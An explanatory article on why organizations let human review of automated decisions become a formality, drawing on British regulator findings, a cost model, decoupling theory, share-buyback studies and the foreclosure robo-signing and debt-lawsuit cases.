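# Organizational incentives that keep human review symbolic

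## What symbolic review is and why an organization might prefer it

In human review, a person must examine an automated output before or after it takes effect. Employers use it when software ranks job applicants, and welfare agencies use it when software flags claimants for possible fraud. Laws and company policies often require it, on the theory that a person will catch the software's mistakes. Whether the person does so depends heavily on working conditions, which are usually set by the organization that runs the system.

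In March 2026 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on automated recruitment. Its chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who receives each candidate's answers to a recruitment tool's questions, along with a score of red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

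Suppose the tool has misjudged one of the red candidates. To correct the mistake, the manager would need time to read the answers, enough evidence in the file to expose the error, and the skill to recognize it, which means knowing roughly what the tool measures and where it goes wrong. The manager would also need the authority to move a red candidate forward and some confidence of not being punished for it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) give nearly the same list in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*: expertise, time, evidence, authority and organizational protection.

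Regulators have known about the last item for years. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalize them for overriding the system's recommendation. Timing matters too, and the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), requires the human to step in before the organization applies the decision, while it can still be changed.

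Meeting one of these conditions doesn't make up for missing another. A manager with full authority but four hundred applications to clear by Friday will probably still reject the ones marked red without reading them.

### "Could" rather than "does"

Symbolic review is human review that exists on paper but could rarely change the outcome, because the reviewer lacks the time, information, authority or reason to disagree. Kasneci and Kasneci call much the same thing "fictional human oversight", and the ICO talks about rubber-stamping. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, contrasts "ceremonial" with substantive review.

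The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the system's recommendation, cannot by itself show whether review is symbolic, because a careful reviewer will also rarely override a good system. If a system errs once in 200 cases, a flawless reviewer will agree with it 99.5% of the time, and a reviewer who approves everything without looking will agree 100% of the time. Frequent overrides do not prove that review is careful either, since a reviewer can override correct recommendations. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the statistics.

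A more direct approach is to test whether the reviewer can catch and stop an error. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting known errors among the cases, counting how many the reviewers find, and recording the average time per case. The ICO's 2019 position was compatible with this. As Data Protection Report summarized it, routine agreement raised a legal problem when the reviewers also could not show that they had genuinely assessed the outputs.

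### What an organization gains

The most obvious reason to prefer symbolic review is that it costs less. Organizations often buy automated systems to save labor, and careful review uses some of that labor again. This incentive may grow as machine output gets cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of checking the result stays tied to human time. As the gap widens, firms reach a point where deploying unverified work is "privately rational", because they keep the gains and other people carry much of the risk. The paper is theoretical and does not measure actual firms. Still, the basic mechanism is easy to recognize, since software can produce ten times as many recommendations next year while reviewers read at about the same speed.

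Legal cover is protection from liability or regulation that an organization gains by showing that a person took part in a decision. Some laws restrict solely automated decisions (those without meaningful human involvement) or attach duties to them, so a firm that can point to a reviewer may fall outside those rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, commented on the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making that it feared "the simple loophole of a human pressing a button" while the system makes every decision that matters. Under the draft, a token gesture does not count as meaningful involvement, so symbolic review gives a firm less protection the more closely it is scrutinized.

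Review also generates proof of compliance. Each approval can leave a name and a time in a log, which the organization can show to an auditor or a customer. In its draft guidance, the ICO tells organizations to keep a record of how the human took part. Such a record takes little effort to produce and is weak evidence of how carefully anyone looked. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government survey figures in which 84% of organizations using AI said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight at all. Those answers don't establish that the checking would catch anything.

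Symbolic review can also make automated decisions more acceptable to the public. The same assessment cites a survey in which 91% of British adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. Promising that a person will look at each case addresses that worry, and most people affected cannot see whether the review takes ten minutes or two seconds. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes the "human in the loop" as one of AI developers' most popular answers to public concern. Legislators like it too. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls the logic "intuitive and politically reassuring" and finds it across current American proposals for AI in government.

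Performance measures affect reviewers and their managers more directly. In an office that counts cases closed per day, a reviewer might agree with the system in one click, while disagreeing may require gathering evidence, writing a justification and persuading a supervisor, all of which lower the reviewer's count. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), reviewers have real authority to override the system only if using it "carries no career cost under a throughput metric". The figures can also make the system look better than it is. An executive who sees 99% agreement on a dashboard may mistake it for 99% accuracy, and then has no obvious reason to give reviewers more time.

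### Design, neglect and drift

None of this proves that anyone meant to create an empty review. An organization can get all five benefits by accident, and equally thin reviews can come about in different ways.

Symbolic review is sometimes deliberate. Managers set the quota or withheld the case file themselves, so they know that reviewers cannot realistically disagree, and they keep the review for its appearance. To establish this, an investigator would want internal messages, targets, or testimony about what managers knew.

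Symbolic review more commonly results from neglect, when someone writes a rule requiring review and nobody checks whether the review works. Most of the ICO's evidence fits this pattern. The regulator engaged with over 30 employers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence indicated that in practice these employers were making solely automated ones. The employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop busy managers from relying too heavily on the scores. They may well have been sincere. Sociologists call this kind of separation between formal rules and what staff do "decoupling", and it can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

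Drift begins with a review that works. As volume grows and the system is usually right, reviewers check a little less carefully each month. This is partly automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when nobody pressures the reviewer. It is also partly a reasonable choice. In a discussion of programmers who approve AI-written code, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a cost-benefit decision in which shallow review makes sense when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who means to be careful.

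Drift can hurt the organization too. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how thoroughly to check the result. Checking takes effort, and finding an error creates more work because the worker has to redo the task by hand. The institution cares about the quality of the finished work, and its interests may differ from the worker's. In the model, delegating can leave the worker better off and the institution worse off. Weak review is then a management failure that the organization would fix if it noticed.

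These histories are hard to tell apart from outside, and research offers limited help. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on the subject is either controlled studies with artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument, and that researchers are only beginning to observe how people oversee AI in real workplaces. The categories can also overlap. A firm that drifted into symbolic review begins to choose it when it discovers the drift, works out what a proper review would cost, and changes nothing.

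### The cost calculation

The organization pays for all of the reviewers' time but bears only the part of the harm from errors that comes back to it through appeals, lawsuits or publicity. The ICO's impact assessment calls this a negative externality, the economists' term for harm to outsiders, because when automated decisions go wrong, individuals often suffer the delay, stress or unfair outcome instead of the organization that deployed the system.

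An invented example shows how large the gap can be. An organization makes 100,000 automated decisions a year, and 5% of them are wrong. Each error does $1,000 of harm. A proper review takes ten minutes at $1 a minute and catches 80% of the errors. The organization bears only 5% of the harm.

Full review costs 100,000 × $10, or $1 million. It catches 4,000 of the 5,000 errors and prevents $4 million of harm to people, so its benefit to the public far exceeds its cost. But the organization would have borne only 5% of that harm, so it would spend $1 million to save itself $200,000.

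Now add a third option, in which the reviewer spends six seconds on each case and catches nothing.

| Invented example | Cost of review | Total harm from errors | Harm returning to the organization | Organization's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $5 million | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Six-second review | $10,000 | $5 million | $250,000 | $260,000 |
| Ten-minute review | $1 million | $1 million | $50,000 | $1.05 million |

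The cost calculation explains why an organization might refuse to pay for real review. On these numbers alone it should have no review at all, but it might keep a person in the process because $10,000 is a small price for legal cover, a compliance record and a reassuring line in the brochure.

Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one case, *e* the error rate, *k* the share of errors that reviewers catch, *H* the harm per error and *r* the share of that harm the organization bears. Review is worthwhile overall when *e* × *k* × *H* is greater than *c*, but it pays the organization only when *r* × *e* × *k* × *H* is greater than *c*. In the example, *e* × *k* × *H* is $40 per case and *c* is $10, so the organization would have to bear at least a quarter of the harm for full review to pay for itself.

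The value of *r* can differ between two kinds of error in the same process. If an employer wrongly advances a weak candidate, the employer lives with the result. If it wrongly rejects a strong one, most of the loss falls on somebody it will never hear from again. The manager in the ICO's case read the green files and glanced at the red ones, which is what the calculation would predict. (It is also what anyone short of time would do when looking for people to hire, so the case doesn't settle the motive.)

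American health insurance gives a rough idea of how often people challenge decisions and get them reversed, because insurers must report denials and appeals. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, counts about 85 million denied in-network claims on the federal insurance marketplace. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of them, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered, so roughly one denial in a thousand was reversed on appeal.

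The pattern is different for prior authorization, where an insurer must approve treatment in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports 4.1 million full or partial denials in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance program for older Americans. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part, so about 9% of all denials were at least partly overturned. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer appeal success rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in marketplace plans.

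These figures show that most denials are never appealed, including whatever share of them was wrong. They are not error rates, because many denials are correct and some reversals happen only because a doctor later supplied a missing document. They also don't separate automated decisions from human ones. A reversal isn't much of a penalty for the insurer, which mostly ends up paying for care it would have owed anyway.

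The underlying logic appears in *Punitive Damages*, where Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued that a chance of escaping liability weakens the incentive to avoid harm, and that courts should make up for this by awarding damages beyond the victim's loss. If only one victim in twenty recovered anything, each award would have to be twenty times the harm to restore the full incentive.

Organizations may check AI work too much under some conditions. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that pay to verify the work of AI agents. It finds that if AI capacity is fixed and no risk is common to all firms, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare, because when every firm checks at once, wages rise and each firm gets a smaller return than it expected. But in the same model, moving a little money from AI capacity into verification would also raise welfare,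 and shared risks strengthen the case for checking.

The simple calculation also omits factors that can reverse its result. One reported scandal can hurt an organization's reputation more than thousands of appeals. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals have duties that apply even when their employer's exposure is small, and some of them will refuse to sign what they have not read. Regulators can punish inadequate review even if no victim complains. Employers without adequate safeguards risk enforcement action and fines, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. In the formula, a credible fine has the same effect as a higher *r*. British employers also have a lawful alternative to symbolic review. They can admit that the decision is automated and apply the safeguards the law then requires, such as letting the people affected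 obtain human intervention.

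## How organizations separate formal rules from daily practice

Sociologists were studying decoupling, the gap between formal rules and what staff do, long before anyone used software to screen job applicants. The classic account is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), a theoretical paper that grew out of qualitative research on schools. Scholars usually explained job titles, departments and written procedures as ways to coordinate complicated work. But researchers who studied organizations firsthand kept finding that staff broke the rules, that many decisions were never carried out, and that inspections were too vague to control much. Meyer and Rowan therefore asked why organizations have so much formal structure if it often fails to control the work.

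### From outside expectations to avoided inspections

Meyer and Rowan start outside the organization, with the public opinion, professional training, laws and court views of negligence that shape shared ideas about how a properly run organization should be structured. They call these ideas "myths", though a myth in this sense can be true. People take the structure's value for granted and expect to see it, whether or not anyone has checked that it works.

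An organization that adopts the structure others expect is accepted as legitimate, which tends to bring it money and protection, while an organization without that structure looks careless. Meyer and Rowan's simplest example is a No Smoking sign, which helps protect a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. They also describe economic analyses that no one may read or believe, but that managers can still cite as proof they acted prudently if a plan fails.

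An organization may require human review because outsiders expect it, without knowing whether it works. In a hypothetical benefits agency, software flags claims for possible fraud. Legislators, journalists and judges expect a caseworker to approve each suspension of payments, so the agency writes a review procedure and adds a signature box to the form. Nobody has tested whether caseworkers can spot the software's mistakes, but the agency would look reckless if it suspended payments without a caseworker's approval.

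The formal structure then conflicts with the work. Outside expectations are general, while the work varies from case to case. Meyer and Rowan note that a government-mandated curriculum may not suit the students in a particular classroom. Expectations from different sources can also contradict each other. In the benefits agency, some flagged claims are obvious and hardly need a reviewer, while others need an investigator for a week. The legislature wants a person to consider every case but also wants decisions within ten days.

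The agency could deal with this conflict openly, but Meyer and Rowan argue that each way of doing so has a drawback. An organization that refuses to adopt the structure loses support. If it follows the rule rigidly and shuts out competing demands, the people who depend on it lose patience. If it admits that the structure doesn't suit the work, it damages its legitimacy. It does a little better by promising reform, but it then concedes that the current arrangement is inadequate.

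Decoupling avoids all of this by keeping the formal structure while letting staff do the work however they can. Managers leave tasks to professionals and don't supervise them closely. They also replace measurable goals with vaguer ones, such as a hospital aiming to "treat" patients rather than cure them, and stop collecting performance data. The benefits agency might adopt the target "100% of suspensions reviewed" and check it by counting signatures, without recording how many wrongful suspensions reviewers prevented.

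This arrangement lasts only if people avoid looking at it too closely, because inspection can expose the gap between rules and practice. Inspection also signals distrust, and Meyer and Rowan argue that it lowers morale because organizations run on the assumption that everyone is competent and acting in good faith. Organizations therefore keep inspections rare or ceremonial. Suppose a supervisor at the agency notices a caseworker approving 90 suspensions an hour. Raising the matter would mean accusing a colleague and perhaps reopening thousands of cases, so it is much easier to assume that the caseworker is very experienced.

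Outsiders often help organizations keep formal rules separate from daily practice. According to Meyer and Rowan, boards, accreditors and government agencies tend to accept credentials and categories at face value because doing so is more stable and certain than inspecting the work.

None of these steps requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan write that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff often work informally to make things turn out well. A caseworker without time to read every file may still phone a colleague about a claim that looks odd. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organizations are good or bad for society overall.

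The theory also suggests where to expect symbolic review. Meyer and Rowan place organizations on a continuum. At one end, outsiders can easily judge the product, and efficiency often determines success. At the other, nobody can easily judge it, and survival depends more on looking proper. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a high school has educated a student poorly. By this reasoning, a person who reviews a warehouse robot's packing is more likely to really check the work than one who approves rejections of job applicants. Customers complain when they get the wrong parcel, but a rejected applicant usually can't tell that anything went wrong.

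### Rules that nobody follows and rules that don't work

Meyer and Rowan mostly had in mind a policy that staff do not follow. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between policy and practice. They argue that another kind of decoupling has become more common and more consequential, a gap between means and ends, in which staff follow the policy but it does not achieve its purpose. They attribute this to growing demands for accountability and transparency, which push organizations to follow their policies in more and more areas, even where nobody knows whether the policies work.

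A caseworker who signs without opening the file is an example of policy–practice decoupling. In means–ends decoupling, the agency follows its policy completely, but the review doesn't achieve its purpose. For example, a caseworker may open every file, spend the required ten minutes on it and fill in the form honestly, yet never catch an error because the file contains only the software's own summary of the claim, or because the mistakes are in bank data the caseworker can't see. Reviewing 1,000 files this way takes about 167 hours.

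The two problems need different evidence and different remedies.

| | Policy–practice decoupling | Means–ends decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer does | Signs without reading | Reads every file and catches nothing |
| What would reveal it | Records of time spent and files opened | Known errors planted among the cases |
| Effect of enforcing the rule | May help, if the review itself is sound | None, because the reviewer already follows it |

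Planting errors, as Kasneci and Kasneci suggest, would show whether the reviewer missed mistakes or had none to find. If a competent reviewer finds 80% of errors, and the chance of missing one doesn't depend on missing another, the probability of missing all three errors in a test is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. So even a small test can give fairly strong evidence that a review isn't working, provided the planted errors resemble real ones.

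Bromley and Powell identify three main consequences of means–ends decoupling: internal structures grow more complex, the organization keeps reforming itself, and resources often shift away from its core goals. At the benefits agency, for example, managers could respond to a scandal by adding a second reviewer and a longer checklist, then commission a dashboard when those don't help either. Each addition would take caseworkers away from investigating claims, and none would put the missing bank data into the file.

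Means–ends decoupling looks like diligence to someone judging a review scheme. The reviewer really did spend the ten minutes per file recorded in the log, so a regulator who looked only for rubber-stamping would probably approve the scheme.

### Courts, auditors and lawmakers

Meyer and Rowan observed that organizations also influence the rules that govern them. They gave the example of car manufacturers, which try to shape the legal standards for a satisfactory car and the rules judges use to decide liability.

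Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, made the related argument that employers help set the standard by which courts judge their compliance with American civil rights law. The law forbids discrimination but leaves it unclear what an employer must do to comply, so employers create visible structures, such as antidiscrimination policies and offices to administer them. As these structures become normal, courts come to accept them as evidence of compliance, even where they have changed little about how the employer treats people.

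*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) summarizes a case that Edelman and three colleagues published in 1991. An affirmative action officer at a small liberal arts college issued policy statements that met legal requirements while preserving discretion over hiring and promotion. This is qualitative evidence about how one employer behaved. Showing that courts defer to such structures would take evidence from judicial decisions.

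Courts could come to accept human review as adequate because it is common. Suppose most large employers adopt a review step with a log and an hour of training. If an applicant later sues one of them, the judge may ask whether the company followed normal industry practice. The company would meet that standard, because employers set it themselves. But a judge can also ask for evidence that reviewers caught mistakes.

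Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, described auditing that checks procedures instead of results. An auditor at the benefits agency might spend an afternoon drawing 50 suspensions at random and confirming that each has a signature, a date and a trained reviewer. Checking whether the 50 decisions were right would mean investigating the claims again, which could take weeks and would require a caseworker's skills. The quick audit would catch an office that had no reviewer, but a reader of the clean report could easily think that the auditor had examined the decisions. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026), a paper on AI governance, cites Power's later work for the point that more oversight does not necessarily mean better control of risk.

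*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) points out that decoupling theory normally assumes policymakers sincerely want the practices they promote, and questions this assumption. A legislature that requires human review but provides no money for inspectors may be naive about what organizations will do, or it may be satisfied with the appearance of control. If it is satisfied with the appearance, an organization that supplies it is giving lawmakers roughly what they wanted.

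### Evidence from share buybacks

Decoupling is difficult to measure across many organizations because someone has to compare what each one promised with what it did. Westphal and Zajac were able to do this for share buybacks, in which a company purchases its own stock from investors. The board approves a maximum number of shares but no exact schedule, and management can end up buying few or none. Investors generally welcome the announcement of a plan, since it suggests that managers are confident and will return spare cash instead of spending it on expansion or perks.

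The study covered 412 large and medium-sized American companies. Between September 1986 and December 1990, these companies adopted 544 buyback plans, compared with 148 in the previous five years. After a plan began, companies bought an average of 9% of the shares available under it per year. They had left an average of 57% of the shares in their earlier plans unbought.

Westphal and Zajac expected more decoupling where the chief executive had more power over the board, because a buyback spends cash that the executive might prefer to control. They combined four measures of that power: how long the executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the executive took office, whether the executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. As expected, companies with more powerful executives carried out less of their buyback plans.

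The effect was small, however. For each standard deviation increase in the executive's power, the share of the plan completed each year was about 0.4 percentage points lower, against that average of 9%. Firms that shared directors with companies that had bought none of their promised shares completed about 2 percentage points less per year than firms whose connected companies had bought all of theirs. Firms that had previously failed to carry out executive pay plans also completed less of their buybacks. The paper interprets these patterns as executives learning, from other boards or from their own past, that a company can announce a plan and not follow through.

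This evidence is observational, and companies have ordinary reasons to abandon a buyback. Westphal and Zajac mention unexpected research projects, price wars and lawsuits, but argue that such events are mostly random and so shouldn't produce a link between executive power and abandoned buybacks. That seems reasonable, although some unmeasured feature of a company could still affect both.

In an earlier study, *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) analyzed long-term incentive plans, which are meant to tie executives' pay to company performance, at over 400 corporations across ten years. The stock market reacted favorably when companies adopted these plans, even if they did not implement them. The researchers found that companies granted no shares in 54% of such plans. Adopting a plan for show also deterred other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's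 control over the board.

That last result may be the most relevant to human review. If a symbolic measure relieves pressure for a real one, a company with a reviewer in place may find it easier to refuse an outside audit or delay fixing the software. Buybacks are a distant comparison, but Westphal and Zajac found no sign that the market grew more skeptical as unfinished plans accumulated, even though researchers could count the shares from existing records. A reviewer's attention is much harder to measure, so outsiders would probably be even slower to notice its absence.

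### Decoupling or lack of capacity

An agency with two caseworkers and 4,000 flagged claims a month might want to review them carefully but be unable to. From outside, it can look the same as an agency that never intended to review anything. The theory may become too broad if every unfulfilled policy counts as ceremonial.

The buyback data count against a simple shortage of funds as the main reason for unfinished plans, at least at large corporations. Westphal and Zajac found that, with other factors held constant, companies with higher cash flow per share bought slightly less of the stock they had promised to buy. If lack of money were the main obstacle, they should have bought more. A public agency with a fixed budget could easily be different.

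Motives also vary among organizations under the same pressure. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) examined 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside the firms. Where managers knew much more than outsiders about the firm's actions, the gap between policy and practice was intentional, and its form depended on how managers saw their interests. Where outsiders made incompatible demands, the gap was unplanned and depended largely on how far managers agreed about what was happening around them.

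In human review, outsiders often can't see how carefully the caseworker reads, so careful review can be faked. They often also want decisions to be fast, cheap and careful, so review is likely to become a makeshift compromise among the three.

One way to tell whether review fails from lack of capacity or from decoupling is to offer the agency an easy test, such as planting ten known errors for reviewers to find. An agency that is sincere but short of staff should want the test, since a bad result would support its request for more caseworkers. Meyer and Rowan's theory implies that a decoupled agency would rather not know the result. However, a sincere agency may also fear what a claimant's lawyer would do with it. A budget increase would also help separate the explanations. If the budget doubles and the time per file stays the same, lack of capacity becomes a much weaker explanation.

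### When ceremonial rules become real

Decoupling isn't always permanent. An organization that adopts a rule for appearance has to appoint someone to look after it, and that person may take the job seriously. The benefits agency might hire a specialist to run its review program mainly to name one in its annual report, but the specialist might then ask repeatedly for the bank data. András Tilcsik's 2010 study of a post-communist government agency, *From Ritual to Reality*, is about this kind of change and draws attention to who works in an organization and what they believe.

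Managers can also close the gap between rules and practice by enforcing the rules, which researchers call recoupling. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) studies this in an urban elementary school, and its subtitle pairs "recoupling processes" with "turmoil". Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests that turmoil is likely because enforcement removes two benefits of decoupling, which lets staff adapt general rules to particular cases and spares everyone the embarrassment of inspection.

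Suppose a new director of the benefits agency wants review to be more than a formality. The director requires caseworkers to spend fifteen minutes on each file and plants ten errors to test them. They miss seven. Each caseworker now finishes four files an hour, so the backlog grows and claimants wait longer. Experienced staff resent spending as long on obvious cases as on difficult ones. The agency also has a written record showing that its past reviews were poor, which raises the question of what to do about everyone whose payments it stopped last year.

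Recoupling can still be worthwhile despite these burdens. If the old review caught nothing, claimants were already bearing the harm from its missed errors, and the agency has only moved the burden to where its managers can see it. Still, these burdens help explain why a director who sincerely wants better review might delay recoupling. They are also a reason to fix the content of the review before enforcing it. Requiring reviewers to spend fifteen minutes on a file that lacks the bank data would replace policy–practice decoupling with means–ends decoupling, at considerable expense.

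### Applying the theory to AI governance

Frimpong extends decoupling theory to companies that use AI. The paper distinguishes "governance formalisation", visible structures such as AI committees and ethics policies, from "governance control", the actual ability to change or stop a system. Frimpong hypothesizes that growing regulation of complex AI can increase the first while weakening the second. Meyer and Rowan described formal structures that organizations kept apart from the work. Frimpong goes further, proposing that the added structures can damage an organization's ability to control the work.

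Four mechanisms are said to produce this result. First, companies divide authority among departments. In an AI lending system, engineers run the infrastructure, compliance staff interpret the regulations, lawyers handle liability and operational managers carry out the decisions, so a human reviewer who spots a faulty recommendation might not know who is allowed to correct the model. Second, companies set up symbolic bodies, such as advisory committees without veto power. Third, they rely on outside vendors whose models they can't fully inspect. Fourth, they get so bogged down in procedure that nobody can act.

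The paper offers propositions and no data, and Frimpong describes them as exploratory. Some need to be more precise before anyone could test them. The first predicts that regulation will leave authority over AI systems less concentrated, but dispersing authority doesn't always weaken control. Companies disperse it on purpose when they set up a compliance department that can block a bad model. The vendor problem would also exist without regulation, since a bank that buys its credit model from another company can't examine how it works. And companies with complicated AI probably attract more rules and also find their systems harder to control, so a simple correlation between regulation and weak control would prove little.

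The ICO's findings about employers don't show that regulation caused the weak review. A better test would compare similar companies before and after a new rule and measure something concrete, such as how long each takes to shut off a model that is making bad decisions.

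## Foreclosure affidavits and debt lawsuits signed unread

American homeowners usually pay their mortgages to a servicer, a company that collects payments for the loan's owner and starts a foreclosure if the payments stop. In 23 states and other jurisdictions, the servicer needs a court's approval to take the home. Bringing an employee to court to testify about every unpaid loan would be slow and expensive, so judges usually accept an affidavit, a written statement that the signer swears to before a notary. If nobody disputes the facts, the judge can grant summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial.

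A judge who relies on a foreclosure affidavit trusts the signer to know something about the loan. Signers generally affirmed that they had personally reviewed the borrower's account and knew how much was due, according to *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), by the inspector general of the US housing department (HUD OIG). Their job was to check the servicer's figures before a court acted on them.

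### Four hundred documents a day

Jeffrey Stephan led the team that signed foreclosure documents at GMAC Mortgage. In June 2010, a lawyer for Nicole Bradbury, who was fighting a foreclosure in Maine, questioned him under oath. He estimated in the transcript, Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and he agreed that the number might have been 10,000 the previous December. About 400 new requests arrived each day.

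An outside law firm drafted each affidavit, filled in the figures and uploaded it. Stephan's staff printed it, stamped his name on it and brought it to him in a folder, without checking whether it was accurate. He compared the principal, interest, late charges and escrow with the figures on GMAC's computer system, looked at the borrower's name, and signed. He did not read every paragraph or check that the exhibits were attached. He agreed that he did not know whether anything in the affidavit was true apart from the amounts and the due date. His staff then took it to a notary, who had not watched him sign.

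Stephan testified that a summary judgment affidavit took him five to ten minutes. But signing 400 documents in an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each. The 400 included deeds and other papers that he may have signed faster, so his estimate could be right for some affidavits, but he can't have spent five minutes on most of the documents. At ten minutes each, they would have taken about eight people a full day.

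He had received three days of training for the job and none on how courts use summary judgment, though he knew that judges relied on what he signed. He relied on the outside lawyers to make sure the documents were accurate, but those lawyers submitted his oath to the court as proof of the documents' accuracy. Beth Ann Cottrell, who signed for JPMorgan Chase, similarly said she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge," in testimony collected in ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*.

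The practice became known as robo-signing. HUD OIG found it at all five of the largest servicers of government-insured mortgages. At Wells Fargo, signers handled hundreds of affidavits a day, and most signers checked only that their own names were typed correctly.

### Targets, titles and thin staffing

Stephan testified that GMAC did not tie his pay to the number of documents he signed. He still had a reason to work quickly, because another 400 requests would arrive the next day.

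At Bank of America the pressure was more explicit. One notary told investigators that the bank set a target of 75 to 80 documents an hour, or one every 45 to 48 seconds, and evaluated him on whether he met it. Two employees testified that they had raised concerns about the notary process and that management told them to continue. (One of the managers did not recall hearing any concerns.)

Some of this was clearly deliberate. Employees at Wells Fargo and Chase told HUD OIG that they had received titles such as vice president solely so they could sign documents, with no other duties or authority. Someone had to decide to give them those titles, whereas signers might have stopped reading gradually without anyone planning it.

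Foreclosures had also grown much faster than the departments that processed them. At the end of 2010, about 2.4 million American mortgages were in foreclosure, and the biggest servicers were handling more than 25,000 foreclosure actions a month. The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators examined 14 servicers that winter. Most had too few staff or had recently hired inexperienced people, and examiners criticized an "undue emphasis on quantitative production and timelines." Servicers put similar pressure on their outside law firms. Servicers that monitored the firms at all often checked things such as responsiveness and timeliness instead of the accuracy of the legal documents, so they would notice a late filing sooner than a faulty affidavit.

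A false affidavit would normally come to light only if the borrower disputed the case and a lawyer questioned the signer, but people who are months behind on a mortgage often can't afford a lawyer. Stephan had been signing for about two years when Bradbury's lawyer questioned him, and it was his third deposition. At the rates he gave, he had probably signed well over 100,000 documents by then.

### The halts, the orders and the settlement

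On September 24, 2010, GMAC, recently renamed Ally, announced that it was suspending evictions in the 23 jurisdictions where foreclosures go through the courts. It blamed a procedural error in some affidavits. Less than three weeks later, it announced that it had so far found no evidence of inappropriate foreclosures, according to HUD OIG's *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). Bank of America and Chase also announced halts that fall.

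In April 2011 federal bank regulators issued consent orders, which are binding enforcement agreements, against the 14 servicers they had examined. Two more servicers later came under similar orders. The companies had to improve staffing and training and supervise their law firms. They also had to hire independent consultants to review foreclosures pending in 2009 and 2010, and compensate borrowers harmed by the companies' errors. About 4.4 million borrowers fell within the scope of that review.

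In February 2012, five servicers (Ally, Bank of America, Citi, Chase and Wells Fargo) agreed to a $25 billion national settlement with the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general. More than $20 billion of this was relief for borrowers, such as lower loan balances and refinancing, and more than $684 million went to the federal government.

The settlement also required signers to review reliable evidence of the default and of the right to foreclose, and required servicers to train them and keep records of every notarization. Signers had already claimed much of this in their affidavits. A more novel rule barred servicers from paying employees or outside firms by volume, or in any other way that encouraged "undue haste."

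The Federal Reserve separately announced $929.7 million in penalties against seven banking organizations. But each company would owe the Treasury only the part it had not spent on helping borrowers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review*. The required corrections also took years. When the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, lifted its orders against three servicers, it restricted the business of six other banks that had not finished theirs, according to National Mortgage Professional's *OCC Terminates Orders Against Three Mortgage Servicers, Imposes Restrictions on Six Others*.

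### Four seconds per lawsuit

Debt collectors had automated even more of the work. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, federal judge McNulty (2014) in New Jersey described how a law firm prepared a suit against Bock over a credit card debt of about $8,000. Midland Funding, which had bought the debt, sent the firm Bock's data electronically. Software checked whether he was dead or bankrupt, and employees who were not lawyers checked other points, such as whether the deadline for suing had passed. The employees then filled in a standard complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, and placed it in a queue for Ralph Gulko, the lawyer who approved the firm's New Jersey cases.

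Gulko saw the complaint on one screen and a summary of the data, with any warnings, on another. If they matched and nothing looked unusual, he typed "GD," for "good," and the system added his electronic signature. He usually reviewed 300 to 400 complaints a day and sometimes as many as 1,000.

On October 20, 2011, the lawyer reviewed 673 debt complaints and approved 663. Computer records show that the complaint against Bock was open for four seconds. At that speed, reviewing all 673 would have taken about 45 minutes.

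The ten rejections show that Gulko's review could stop a case if something was visibly wrong on the screens. But the complaint began by stating that Midland owned Bock's account, and nobody at the firm had seen his card agreement or the contract that transferred his debt to Midland. Gulko could not have learned from the two screens whether Midland owned the account, however long he studied them, so this was partly a case of means–ends decoupling.

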